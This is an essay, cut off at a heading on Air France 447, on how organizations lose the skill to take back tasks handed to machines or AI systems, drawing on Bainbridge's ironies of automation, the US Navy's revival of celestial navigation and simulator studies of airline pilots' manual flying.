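# Loss of institutional skill as a barrier to taking back automated functions

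## The argument, and what an organization needs to resume a task

An organization that hands a task to a machine usually assumes that it could give the task back to people if it had to. Research on automation since the early 1980s offers reasons to doubt this. People who no longer do a task get worse at it, the best of them leave or retire, and their successors never learn it. If this goes far enough, a delegation that everybody understood as temporary becomes very hard to end, even though nobody decided to make it permanent. The question is how often the loss of skill prevents an organization from taking back a function, which means having people perform it again to the required standard.

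In a hypothetical example, a regional agency decides claims for unemployment benefit. A recession triples the number of claims in two months, the agency's 300 caseworkers cannot keep up, and the director gives an AI system authority to decide claims until the backlog clears. This is an emergency delegation, in which a machine gets authority over a task during a crisis with the stated intention of ending the arrangement afterwards. The backlog clears within a year, but the agency keeps the system because it is quick and cheap and few claimants complain. Five years later, with several thousand new claims arriving every week, a new government wants caseworkers to decide claims again. Of the original 300, 60 still work at the agency, mostly on appeals or the telephones, and none has decided a new claim in four years. Another 90 people have joined in the meantime and have never decided a claim.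 The handbook describes rules that the legislature has since amended twice.

The argument that the agency is stuck has four steps:

1. People stop practising a task once they have delegated it.
2. Capacity that nobody uses decays.
3. Rebuilding it costs more, or takes longer, than the organization will bear.
4. So the delegation stays, whatever those in charge would now prefer.

The first step is true almost by definition, unless the organization pays people to keep practising. The fourth follows from the other three. The historical cases can test the second and third, which are matters of fact and degree. The US Navy went back to teaching navigation by the stars, and an accounting firm removed software that had done part of its accounting. Hospitals and an aluminium producer had to work by hand after cyberattacks, and American weapons laboratories had to remake a material that nobody had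 produced for years. Airline pilots, shipyards, and doctors and programmers who use AI provide further evidence of how quickly ability fades.

The words "will bear" in the third step can be read in two ways. On the strong reading, rebuilding is impossible because nobody is left who knows how to do the task or teach it. On the weaker reading, rebuilding is possible but slow and expensive, and managers find a reason each year to put it off. The weaker reading is easier to believe, and the delay it describes would still be enough to keep the machine in place.

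Automation can also stay in place because it is useful, even when people still have the skill to replace it. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, note that the gains from automation typically let it remain in place more or less indefinitely. The invented agency kept its system for five years simply because it worked. A system's continued use is therefore no evidence that people could not replace it. Evidence has to come from cases where an organization tried to take the task back, or where the system failed and people had to do the work themselves.

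### The ironies of automation

The standard source for the first two steps is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. It deals mainly with process plants, where operators keep flows and temperatures at their targets, and takes some examples from aircraft cockpits. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, links the paper's timing to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Investigators had blamed operator errors for the accident, and managers, designers and regulators were calling for systems without human operators. Bainbridge replied that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator the tasks the designer cannot think how to automate. Those tasks often include stepping in when the automatic system fails.

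Her reasoning about manual skill starts from studies that Edwards and Lees had gathered in 1974, which compared experienced and inexperienced operators as they moved a process to a new level. Experienced operators made few adjustments and brought the output smoothly to its target, while inexperienced operators made it swing back and forth around the target. But physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how strongly and when to act, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time watching an automated process may now be an inexperienced one. Such an operator may set the plant swinging and then be unable to tell whether the odd readings come from a fault or from their own clumsy corrections. Operators also tend to be called on to take over when something is already wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

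Knowledge also fades without use. People recall what they use often (Bainbridge's counterexample is a subject passed in a school examination and not thought about since), and they come to understand how a process behaves only by working with it and getting feedback on the results. They do not retain classroom teaching without practice. Some knowledge lasts only for the shift. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but a person summoned by an alarm has not had that time.

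She considered having operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on simulators. Neither remedy covers everything, since nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, and written procedures can't cover one either. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

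Later writers have turned Bainbridge's argument into a rule that the more reliable a machine is, the less prepared its operator is to take over. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends this rule to people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out many-step tasks largely on their own. Bainbridge was more cautious. She measured no decay in skill herself, wrote "may" where later writers often write "will", and reported only as "some concern" the idea that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not be expected to have. Strauch counted 1,800 scholarly works citing her paper by November 2016 and judged the problems it described still unresolved. The citation count indicates how many people found her reasoning persuasive, but not how fast people lose skill in any particular job.

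A plant operator in Bainbridge's control room may have minutes or seconds to take over. The invented agency has months, and it can leave the AI system running while caseworkers relearn the work, so it avoids the worst feature of the situation Bainbridge describes. But the agency has lost most of its caseworkers, whereas Bainbridge's operator still works at the plant.

### What the agency would have to put back

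Skill decay is the decline in one person's ability to perform a task without practice. An organization can lose the ability to perform a task even if none of its people have forgotten anything. Its institutional capacity is everything it needs to perform the task: trained staff, procedures, tacit knowledge, equipment, and a way to train newcomers. An organization can lose these in different ways.

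Staff retire, resign or move to other work, and those who stay get out of practice. This loss is the easiest to see, since any personnel office can count the remaining staff, but the count overstates how many can still do the work. Not all of the agency's 60 remaining caseworkers could start deciding claims right away.

Procedures are the written rules, forms, checklists and sign-off requirements. They seldom vanish, but they go out of date, because while a machine does the work, people update the machine and have no reason to update the handbook. Even a current handbook would not be enough because, as Bainbridge argued about operators, the person is there to fill in what the instructions leave out.

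People fill the gaps largely with tacit knowledge, which they use but have not written down, and often cannot. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the example of an accountant who may know what it means to write off a fixed asset (such as a machine or a building) and why firms do it, but not how to do it. A textbook can cover the first kind of knowledge. At the agency, the second kind might be a caseworker's sense that a certain vague phrase in an employer's letter usually means a disputed dismissal. The agency loses this knowledge when the people who have it leave, and because nobody listed it, there is no record to check for what is missing.

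A caseworker's equipment is case-file software, screens and perhaps an archive. Other jobs need furnaces, jigs and instruments. Organizations sell equipment, scrap it or let the licence lapse, and suppliers stop making it. An organization with money can usually get the equipment back, after a delay.

The way to train newcomers can rebuild the other parts, so losing it does the most damage. Training takes experienced people with time to teach and a supply of easy work on which a beginner's mistakes do little harm. Automation tends to remove that supply first, since machines can handle the easy cases soonest. As long as the agency can train people, it can fix a shortage of caseworkers by paying enough and waiting for recruits to learn. Once the last person who could teach has left, it has to look to an outside reservoir of people beyond its current staff who can still do the task, such as retirees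 or people at vendors and other institutions. A neighbouring agency that never automated could lend instructors. But if all the neighbours bought the same system in the same recession, they have been losing their own skilled people over the same five years.

Researchers who try to measure such losses often treat an organization's accumulated production experience as a single stock. Organizational forgetting is the decline of that stock over time, whatever the cause. The retention rate is the share of skill or experience that survives a stated period, such as a month. Small monthly losses compound, so a hypothetical retention rate of 98 percent a month would leave 78 percent of the stock after a year and about 30 percent after five years. Real rates vary widely between tasks.

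The obvious protection is a manual fallback, with people and procedures kept ready to do the task if the machine is unavailable. The agency could have had a small team decide one claim in twenty by hand throughout, much like Bainbridge's period of hands-on control in every shift. It would have paid the team's salaries every year but benefited only when the machine failed or somebody wanted the function back.

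Without a fallback, switching the system off restores very little. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) makes this point about withdrawn AI systems in general. Organizations often believe that ability will return by itself, but they may instead be short of skilled staff, tacit knowledge and confidence in human judgement. The claim is plausible, but the paper is conceptual and offers little evidence for it. One of its two illustrations comes from a benefits office. From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning algorithm to flag childcare benefit applications as possibly fraudulent. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authorities had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. Frimpong documents the effects on the families and on public trust, and the slow compensation. He does not record whether officials could still assess applications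 well without the algorithm, which is the evidence the argument about skill would need.

### Forgetting, never learning, and not noticing

The agency's 60 long-serving employees have undergone deskilling, which means they lost a skill they once had because they relied on a machine. Its 90 newcomers are a case of never-skilling, which means they didn't acquire the skill because a machine already did the task. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) prefers the term "skill erosion" to "deskilling" because writers since Braverman in 1974 have also used "deskilling" for a deliberate management strategy of shifting work to cheaper, less skilled labour.

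The term never-skilling is used mostly in medicine, where teachers worry about students who train with AI. Natali and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, call the same thing "upskilling inhibition" and fear a generation of clinicians less prepared to work without AI. Cottingham (2026), in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, reports one research team's proposal that it happens in three ways. AI supplies the answers, so students never develop the reasoning; they do not learn when to trust an output and when to check it; and they lose the habit of noticing their own uncertainty. If that is right, people who have never done the task will also be poor judges of how well AI does it.

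When an organization takes back claims decisions, staff who once made them may need a refresher course, while staff who never did need a full apprenticeship and a teacher. Ordinary turnover steadily replaces the first group with the second, so the length of a delegation matters even if individuals remember their skills well.

Both kinds of loss can be latent, meaning that nobody notices them while the machine works and they show only once it is removed. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues used "latent" in this sense in their 2018 paper, and in the later one they add that workers and managers may both be unaware of the erosion. The usual measures, such as whether claims go out on time and how many contain errors, cannot reveal it because they describe the person and the machine together. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, points to emerging evidence from medicine that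 good performance with an aid may conceal poorer performance after its withdrawal, and proposes testing clinicians periodically with the AI off. An agency that never runs such a test will go on believing that it can take its function back, and may delegate more as a result.

The decay in step two is not inevitable. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues reviewed earlier work on business software and found that some studies reported strong deskilling, some reported none, and others reported that workers knew less about the task but more about the system. They suggest that knowledge is more likely to degrade where nothing mentally demanding replaces the manual work. Some losses are also harmless. Hardly anyone regrets losing the skills that typing made obsolete, and an organization doesn't need to remember how to perform a function it will never want back.

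### Automated tasks and tasks that merely stopped

The historical cases are of two kinds, which are easy to confuse. In some, a machine took over the task and kept producing results, as with autopilots and accounting software. In others, the task stopped, as when a shipyard finished its last order or a plant closed its line because nobody needed the product for a while.

Skill fades from disuse in both cases, and stopped production lines left good records of hours and costs. Those records give some evidence of how fast skill decays and what it costs to rebuild, but much less about the choice in step three. A manufacturer that cannot restart a line has no product, which is a strong reason to keep paying until the line runs. The benefits agency has a working machine, so if retraining goes badly it can easily give up and leave the machine on. The machine also gives the agency time to retrain,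 and its past decisions could serve as practice material, but it sets the standard that returning caseworkers have to meet.

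## The US Navy's return to celestial navigation

Between 1998 and 2006 the US Navy stopped teaching its people to navigate by the stars, because satellites had taken over finding a ship's position. It started teaching the skill again in 2011 so that crews could manage if the electronics failed. The satellites had worked throughout, and the Navy meant to keep using them. Restoring a manual fallback is a more modest goal than taking back the function for everyday use, so the case is mainly useful for judging how hard it is to rebuild a fallback after letting it go.

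### How a sextant fix works

A sextant is a hand-held instrument that measures the angle between the horizon and a star, a planet, the moon or the sun. To take a sight, the navigator measures this angle while somebody notes the time to the second. Because the Earth turns, a clock error of four seconds can shift the result by a nautical mile. A nautical almanac, a yearly book of tables, gives the point on the Earth's surface that the star was directly above at that moment. The higher the star is in the sky, the closer the ship is to that point, so one sight places the ship somewhere on a large circle around it.

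To draw the useful part of the circle, the navigator assumes a position and uses reduction tables to find how high the star would appear from there. For each sixtieth of a degree between that height and the measured angle, the circle lies one nautical mile from the assumed position, towards the star or away from it. This short piece of the circle is nearly straight, so the navigator can draw it as a line on the chart. A second star gives a second line, and the ship is where the two cross.

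A navigator must see a star and the horizon at the same time, which is possible only briefly at dusk and dawn, when there are no clouds. The arithmetic is also tedious. In the Associated Press' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* (2015), Lt. Cmdr. Ryan Rogers, who taught navigation at the Academy, said a skilled person might get within 1.5 miles. By 1995 the Global Positioning System (GPS), a network of military satellites, could give a ship's position to within feet, at any hour and with no arithmetic for the navigator to do.

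### Who stopped teaching it, and when

Different accounts date the end of the Navy's celestial navigation training to 1998, 2000 or 2006. These dates can all be right, because several institutions train Navy personnel and each made its own changes.

| Who | Stopped | Resumed | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midshipmen at the Naval Academy | Full course in 1998, remaining lessons by 2006 | Summer 2015 | About three hours of theory |
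| Officer trainees at civilian universities (ROTC) | 2000 | Pilot programmes in autumn 2015 | Short survey courses |
| Officers training as ship navigators | 2006 | 2011 | The whole method, with sextant practice |
| Enlisted quartermasters, who assist the navigator | 2006 | Planned for 2016 | 40 hours added to their school by 2019 |

The Academy's dates are the most confusing because sources differ on when it stopped teaching celestial navigation. A curriculum review that began in 1996 found the required course outdated, and the superintendent, after consulting ship commanders, replaced it with extra lessons on computer navigation. The Associated Press dated the cut to 1998 and reported that some lessons continued for a few years. In *Charting a New Course*, the Academy's announcement of the revival, Arneson (2015) wrote that the Academy removed the subject in 2006, presumably referring to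 the remaining lessons. The 2006 date for the fleet comes from Lt. Cmdr. Kate Meadows, a Navy spokeswoman, who also said navigators' training returned in 2011.

The date for enlisted sailors is less certain. Meadows expected their training to begin in autumn 2016. DVIDS's *Written in the Stars*, a military news story from the aircraft carrier Eisenhower, says celestial navigation returned to the enlisted school in 2015, while a later account by two Navy navigators says 2017. Military.com's *Navy Reinstates Celestial Navigation Course* described the plan as a requirement for "all newly enlisted sailors" to study the stars in an advanced navigation course, which seems to confuse the quartermasters with the midshipmen. The clearest evidence is the U.S. Navy's *First Class Graduates from Updated SWOSU QM A School* (2019), which reports that 40 hours of celestial navigation were added to an eight-week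 course. According to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Bolsters Navigation Training for Quartermasters* (2019), the Navy revised that course after the fatal collisions of the destroyers Fitzgerald and McCain, so the added hours were part of a wider effort to fix navigation training.

Formal training for ship navigators lapsed for only about five years, so many people who had learned celestial navigation earlier must still have been serving. The Eisenhower's senior navigator, for instance, began practising in 1999 and was later training the carrier's navigation team. The gap was longer for junior officers. Rogers said the Navy didn't teach them celestial navigation for about ten years, so new lieutenants had never learned it, an example of never-skilling.

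### The reasons for bringing it back

In Michigan Public's 2016 radio report *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers*, Rear Adm. Michael White, then head of Navy training, said the Navy had cut celestial navigation because young officers also had to learn the Voyage Management System, its electronic chart system, and there was not enough training time for both. Later versions of the system were easier to use and needed less instruction, so some training time was available by the time the Navy worried about losing GPS.

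The worry was partly that enemies could jam the satellites' signals, hack the systems that use them, or shoot the satellites down in a large war. Press coverage in 2015 focused on cyberattack, but Arneson wrote that cyber threats were not the most likely cause of failure and also mentioned electrical faults and satellite malfunctions.

White also wanted officers to understand what the screen was showing them. A 2017 article in *Proceedings*, the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine, links several groundings to too much trust in electronic navigation. In 2013 the minesweeper Guardian ran onto a reef in the Philippines that its digital chart showed in the wrong place. GPS had not failed, and a sextant could not have corrected the chart. The crew had stopped checking the display against other evidence, which is a different loss from forgetting how to take a sight. Teaching the manual method may also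 help here, if people who have worked out a position by hand are better at noticing an implausible one. Walter O'Donnell, who runs the Navy's course for ship navigators, gives this reason for starting students on paper, though nobody has published a test of it.

### Three hours, 26 hours and a voyage

Three hours of instruction at the Academy was not enough to train a navigator, and its staff did not claim it was. The lessons consisted of slides, homework and tests on theory. A spokeswoman told the sailing magazine Ocean Navigator that midshipmen "do not learn to use the sextant." Nearly 600 midshipmen a year also encountered celestial navigation on summer training cruises, but Arneson claims only that they learned its benefits and what a day's navigation work involves.

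The Surface Warfare school in Newport, Rhode Island, which trains ship navigators, gave officers 26 hours of classroom work and sextant practice. Ocean Navigator reported that the course covered everything from timekeeping to plotting a fix. That is enough time for a student to learn to carry out each step, but probably not to do so reliably on a moving deck at dawn. Merchant academies require much more repetition. The Massachusetts Maritime Academy's *Cel Nav Project* (2017) required cadets on its training ship to report for star sights every morning and evening on training days, and an officer had to witness and initial each practice sight.

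*Ships Must Practice Celestial Navigation* (O'Donnell and Chlaupek, 2025) gives the best account of what proficiency takes. In February 2022, O'Donnell and Caroline Stanton Chlaupek, the navigator of the USS Essex, took the amphibious assault ship from Hawaii to San Diego without electronic navigation, covering more than 1,800 nautical miles in five days. The ship strayed five miles off its track on the first day, then kept within two miles, and they were plotting within one mile by the time they reached San Diego. They routinely had no fix for 12 hours at night, and cloud twice stretched the gap beyond 15 hours. Both spent about 18 hours a day on or near the bridge, and the hand calculations alone took three or four. Sailors elsewhere on the ship watched its true position and would have stepped in if it had gone ten miles off track.

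The crew had prepared for months. Chlaupek began training the bridge team when she arrived in April 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *Stars Guide Essex Home*, and during the deployment the team kept practice plots from San Diego to Guam and again from Japan to Hawaii. The Navy's leading instructor was also on board. The voyage is therefore evidence of what a willing, prepared crew can do with expert help, but it is weak evidence about ordinary crews. O'Donnell himself said the trip proved the Navy had at least one such navigator and that he bet there were a few more.

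How much skill a crew needs depends on which systems have failed. O'Donnell and Chlaupek think any graduate of the navigators' course or the quartermasters' school can find a ship's position with a sextant, paper charts and STELLA, a Navy program that does the calculations. That would be enough if an enemy jammed GPS but the ship still had power. The crew needs the full hand method, which takes the most practice, only if the ship has lost its computers as well.

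### Why restarting was cheap

Nobody seems to have published what the revival cost, but what it required was inexpensive and mostly already available. The method is fully written down. The almanacs and tables stayed in print, and the Academy could build its lessons around an existing textbook, *Dutton's Nautical Navigation*. Some of the skill is tacit, such as holding a sextant steady on a rolling ship, but a beginner can acquire it by taking many sights and checking the results. A sextant cost about $1,500 in 1998, and the Academy had kept its sextants despite inquiries from people who wanted them for museums and yachts.

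The Navy also got help from the US Merchant Marine Academy at Kings Point, New York, which trains officers for commercial ships and had never stopped teaching celestial navigation. One of its instructors, Capt. Timothy Tisch, shared materials to help the Naval Academy rebuild its programme. In 2016, Commander Justin Harts, captain of the destroyer Benfold, was taking four Kings Point midshipmen on patrol. Harts admits in *CELNAV US Merchant Marine Cadets Help Navy Knock Rust Off Sextants* that he was "pretty rusty" and not up to teaching the subject himself, so he challenged the students to work with his quartermasters and take the ship from Japan to Guam without GPS. They were never more than four miles off track in 1,341 miles, and their only modern equipment was a watch and a pocket calculator.

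Such a reserve of skill can also disappear. In the early 1980s a retired Navy captain, Terry Carraway, founded the Navigation Foundation to keep in touch with people who had taught celestial navigation, in case the country had to shut GPS down in an emergency. The foundation had more than 500 navigators at its peak but disbanded in 2002 because, in Carraway's words, "The old celestial navigators all passed away." Kings Point lasted longer because it kept training new navigators.

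GPS also made the relearning easier. On the practice crossings, the Essex's crew compared their plots with the satellite position, so they could see every mistake and its size while the ship stayed safe. Few automated tasks have such a reliable way to check human work. The benefits agency's retrained caseworkers could compare their decisions with the AI system's, but they couldn't tell from a disagreement which decision was wrong.

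Restoring the training took few resources, but it was slow. Navigators' training resumed in 2011, and the first quartermasters to receive the 40 added hours at their school graduated eight years later. Celestial navigation does not take eight years to learn, so the delay more likely came from other demands on the training schedule.

### A requirement on paper

Restoring a course doesn't ensure that anyone uses the skill afterwards. Rogers spent two weeks studying the stars in 2004, before the Navy ended the training, and then served as a navigator on a cruiser without ever needing a sextant. The Coast Guard had a similar problem, even though its 2016 navigation standards required the largest classes of ships to "maintain proficiency in the art of celestial navigation." According to the *Proceedings* article, most sextants got more attention during the annual property inventory than from watch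 officers, but this is an impression and not based on a count.

Since 2015 the US Navy's navigation manual has required every ship to complete a day's work in celestial navigation, meaning a full set of sights and calculations, each day. O'Donnell asked more than 1,000 students on the navigators' course whether they had ever done one, and fewer than half said yes. Most admitted that it was the first part of the job they gave up when administrative duties piled up. This was an informal question rather than a survey, but students answering their own instructor had more reason to overstate their practice than to hide it. Some ships do comply, and the Eisenhower's crew reported practising daily. The newspaper Lookout reports that junior naval officers in Canada must complete training that includes celestial navigation before promotion to lieutenant, so neglecting the skill can hold back their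 promotion.

The Navy has since tightened its requirements. The April 2025 and January 2026 editions of its occupational standards, *Quartermaster (QM)*, list fixing a position by morning or evening stars as a core task for junior petty officers and require more senior ones to be able to supervise a day's celestial work without GPS. In summer 2026 the U.S. Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet* reported that the commander of the surface fleet had ordered all ships to practise celestial navigation on open-ocean crossings. The order, coming eleven years after the daily rule, suggests that the rule was not working. By then the navigators' course, which ran for four weeks until 2015, had grown to seven.

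The Navy does not appear to publish any measure of how well its crews can navigate by the stars. An instructor credited the longer course with a 17 percent rise in graduation and pass rates among enlisted students, but the course also covers radar and electronic charts, and passing it does not measure skill a year later. Research outside the Navy has barely begun to measure this skill. Leclerc and Obeng (2026), in *An Exploratory Study to Measure Sextant Technical Skills*, recruited 34 working seafarers, from cadets to captains, for written tests on the sextant's parts and common errors. They also planned a practical test in which participants would calibrate a sextant, but none of the 34 took it. The written scores were not significantly related to rank, years at sea or how often people used a sextant.

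The Navy could get a better measure from a test based on the Essex voyage. It would pick ships at random in mid-ocean, blank their bridge displays without warning, and record how far each crew's plotted position was from the true one after two days. As on the Essex, sailors below would watch the GPS as a safeguard.

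## Airline pilots and manual flying

Airlines never stopped teaching their pilots to fly by hand. The pilots are the manual fallback for the autopilot, and regulators require airlines to keep testing them. Researchers have also put working pilots into simulators, switched off the automation and recorded how well they flew, which nobody seems to have done for naval navigators. The pilots' case therefore gives some idea of how well people keep a manual skill when their organization pays to maintain it and they still work in the cockpit, but mostly watch a machine fly.

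### What the automation does

On a jet such as the Boeing 747-400, several systems share the work of flying. Before departure, the pilots type the route into a flight management computer as a list of waypoints with courses, altitudes and speeds. In flight, the computer tracks the aircraft's position and directs it to each waypoint in turn. A flight director calculates how much to bank or raise the nose to stay on the route, and displays this on the instruments as a command. The autopilot moves the controls, and the autothrottle sets the engine power. A separate alerting system monitors the equipment, identifies many kinds of failure and displays recommended responses.

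Pilots can switch these systems off in stages. With the autopilot off and the flight director on, a pilot moves the controls but only has to follow the displayed commands. With both off, the pilot flies on raw data, which means reading height, speed and heading from the basic instruments and deciding how to move the controls.

Most airline flights involve only a few minutes of hand flying, just after take-off and just before landing, and the two pilots take turns at it. Long-haul pilots get the least practice because they make few flights. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) reports that short-haul pilots at one European airline had each made about 16 landings in the previous 30 days. Long-haul captains had averaged 3.5, and long-haul first officers, who are second in command, had averaged 2.4.

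If the autopilot disconnects, a pilot has to take the controls at once and hold a safe attitude and speed. The crew also has to work out what failed, where the aircraft is and what the route requires next. *Leans Illusion in Hexapod Simulator Facilitates Erroneous Responses to Artificial Horizon*, a study of how pilots misread one instrument, cites an analysis in which more than 60 percent of investigated accidents involved manual handling errors. These errors often occurred around when pilots took over from the automation. Bainbridge pointed out that people tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, so the errors are not by themselves evidence of lost skill.

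### Four months without practice

*Degradation of Learned Skills* (Gardlin and Sitterley, 1972) describes the classic 1960 experiment on forgetting how to fly. Robert Mengelkoch and two colleagues trained 26 students at the University of Illinois in a Link trainer, an early flight simulator. After four hours of classes, the students flew the same 50-minute mission once a day, half of them for five days and the rest for ten. They then went about 121 days without practice.

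When the students came back, they had forgotten a good deal about procedures. Mengelkoch's team measured the loss as the increase in errors divided by the number of errors a student could have made. It was 16.5 percent for students with ten sessions and 20.1 percent for those with five. The loss was greatest, at 21 and 28 percent, for procedures that students carried out without having to fly at the same time. Control of the aircraft also got worse, but *The Doing*, Gawron's (2019) review of research on skill retention, reports that this loss was smaller than the loss for procedures.

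Later writers sometimes call these students pilots, but none spent much more than eight hours in the trainer. Airline pilots have thousands of hours of experience, and the reviews agree that people who learned a skill more thoroughly perform it better after a break. The reviews are less conclusive about whether physical and mental skills decay in fundamentally different ways. Gardlin and Sitterley argue that procedures are harder to remember mainly because their steps follow less of a pattern than steering does.

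Pilots also relearn quickly. Gawron cites a 1971 study of commercial licence holders whose instrument flying had deteriorated over several years. They needed 25 minutes of ground instruction and an hour and a half in the air to regain proficiency, while private pilots needed 50 minutes and two and a half hours. If airlines wanted pilots to do much more of the flying by hand, refresher training on this scale would be a minor expense, though it would not help a crew whose autopilot has just disconnected.

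### Sixteen pilots in a 747 simulator

Airline pilots fly constantly with the automation on, and they are supposed to check what it does. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested which manual flying skills these pilots retain. They recruited 16 paid volunteers who were working 747-400 pilots at US airlines. The seven captains and nine first officers had flown an average of 17,844 hours, including 623 in the past year. Each spent about five hours in a NASA simulator, flying around Memphis, an airport most of them did not know. A second pilot carried out routine jobs on request but offered no advice and pointed out no problems.

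All 16 pilots had trained thoroughly in flying on raw data early in their careers. Eleven said they at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to maintain their skills, but only two ever switched off the flight director as well.

The first part of the test covered scanning the instruments and handling the controls. The pilots followed a programmed route through an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away. They used the autopilot only on the arrival. Casner and colleagues counted an error if a pilot strayed by more than 10 knots or 300 feet, or far enough off course to move the course indicator's needle to the end of its scale. On the approach, a radio beam called the localizer marks the correct path from side to side, and another called the glide slope marks the correct descent. The table gives the number of assignments on which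 pilots made an error.

| Phase and assignment | Autopilot | By hand, with flight director | By hand, on raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: course | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Arrival: speed | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Arrival: altitude | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| Approach: localizer | – | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Approach: glide slope | – | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Approach: speed | – | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
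| Approach: altitude | – | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Missed approach: course | – | 1 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Missed approach: speed | – | 2 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| Missed approach: altitude | – | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

On the arrival and the approach, the differences between the columns were not statistically significant. The exception was speed on the missed approach, a busy few minutes in which pilots on raw data missed more than a third of their assignments. The paper's running text reverses these two conditions. Casner and colleagues concluded that the physical skills were rusty but largely intact. They also doubted that following a flight director does much to keep a pilot's instrument scan sharp, and this was the kind of practice most of the 16 pilots were getting.

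### Losing the place, and misreading a failure

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by ground radio beacons, without the flight management computer. All of them had learned this method, but none still practised it. Fifteen of the 16 could tune a beacon and fly to it, so they had not forgotten how the equipment worked. Their mistakes came from losing track of the flight. Four never set the final approach course printed on their chart and passed two miles or more to the side of the point where they should have begun the missed approach. Three others announced that point at least three miles too early or too late. Three pilots descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after giving up the landing. Four read out an altitude from the chart but did not descend to it. Only one pilot made none of these errors.

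Casner and colleagues then secretly disabled the alerts that would normally identify an instrument fault, and made instruments fail. When one altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five did not check it against the other altimeters. All five strayed from their altitude, as did seven of the 11 who checked. When one heading indicator drifted, nine of the 16 worked out what had happened.

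The hardest failure was a blockage that made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong. Fifteen pilots eventually diagnosed it, but fifteen also followed the false readings until they triggered the stick shaker, which rattles the control column when the aircraft is close to a stall. Half the pilots triggered it no more than twice, while the other half triggered it between 4 and 13 times before they had solved the problem. Pilots who said their airline's regular training included puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest, perhaps because such training covers only a few familiar failures.

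About every two minutes, an experimenter also asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something else. Pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight in 20 percent of their answers when the flight management computer was navigating and 5 percent when it was off. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stick shaker more often (0.76).

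Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep the skill if they follow along while the computer navigates, and lose it if they daydream. If so, pilots could maintain the skill at no cost to the airline. But the researchers observed each pilot's attention for only one day in a simulator, and people who daydream may be worse at tasks that need sustained attention, whatever they do at work. The correlations can't separate these explanations, and they come from only 16 people.

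Calling any of this decay is also difficult because nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers. The only evidence that they once navigated better is that they had all been trained to do it. The comparison between physical and mental skills is a little unfair to the mental ones, because every pilot who lands an aircraft gets some practice with the controls, while none of the 16 had recently practised with beacons.

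### A finer measurement of hand flying

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, found less reassuring results for the physical skills. They tested 126 pilots whom one European airline's rostering department had picked at random. The four groups were captains and first officers on the short-haul Airbus A320 and captains and first officers on the long-haul A340. In the simulator, the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown at Munich, in gusty wind and light rain, with cloud down to 270 feet. Each pilot then had to fly the approach on raw data, keeping as close to the localizer and glide slope as possible.

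Long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots, and a pilot's fleet predicted the result better than any other factor. Recent practice mattered more than total hours, hours on the aircraft type or years since flight school. The long-haul captains had logged almost 15,000 hours on average, more than four times as many as the short-haul first officers. Age doesn't easily explain the gap, because the short-haul captains were on average seven years older than the long-haul first officers.

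*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), a smaller study from the same research group, indicates how serious the deviations were. It compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers, probably including some pilots from the larger study. The captains strayed more than twice as far as the first officers by the usual measure of average error. Seven captains and two first officers went outside the limits allowed in a pilot licensing test.

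In an early analysis of part of the data, long-haul captains moved the sidestick more often than short-haul first officers did, and more often pushed it in two directions at once. In the full sample, pilots who mostly corrected one direction at a time kept closer to the path. These results are close to what Bainbridge expected of an experienced operator who has had too little practice.

The weak point of these studies is that the two fleets flew different aircraft. An A340 weighs more than four times as much as an A320, which may explain some of the gap. Haslbeck and his co-authors reply that Airbus designed the two to handle alike and that the licensing limits are the same for both. Older studies with other designs also found that recent practice matters, so the aircraft is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

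These results conflict less with Casner's than they seem to. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as a needle at the end of its scale, while the European researchers measured every small deviation and applied a tighter limit. A pilot could therefore be noticeably less precise without making an error that Casner would have counted. Casner also compared the same pilots with more and less automation, and had too few people who regularly flew on raw data to say much about the effect of practice. His pilots were volunteers and may have been better than average, a bias the European team tried to avoid by using almost no volunteers. His 16 pilots flew the 747, a long-haul aircraft, so they probably resembled the weaker groups in the European sample. Even on his coarse measure, up to three of them went off the localizer or glide slope on raw data, a proportion not far from the seven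 captains in 27.

Both sets of results are consistent with pilots whose hand flying has become less precise but who could usually still land the aircraft. The navigation and diagnosis errors are more worrying, and the European studies did not test for them.

### Air France 447

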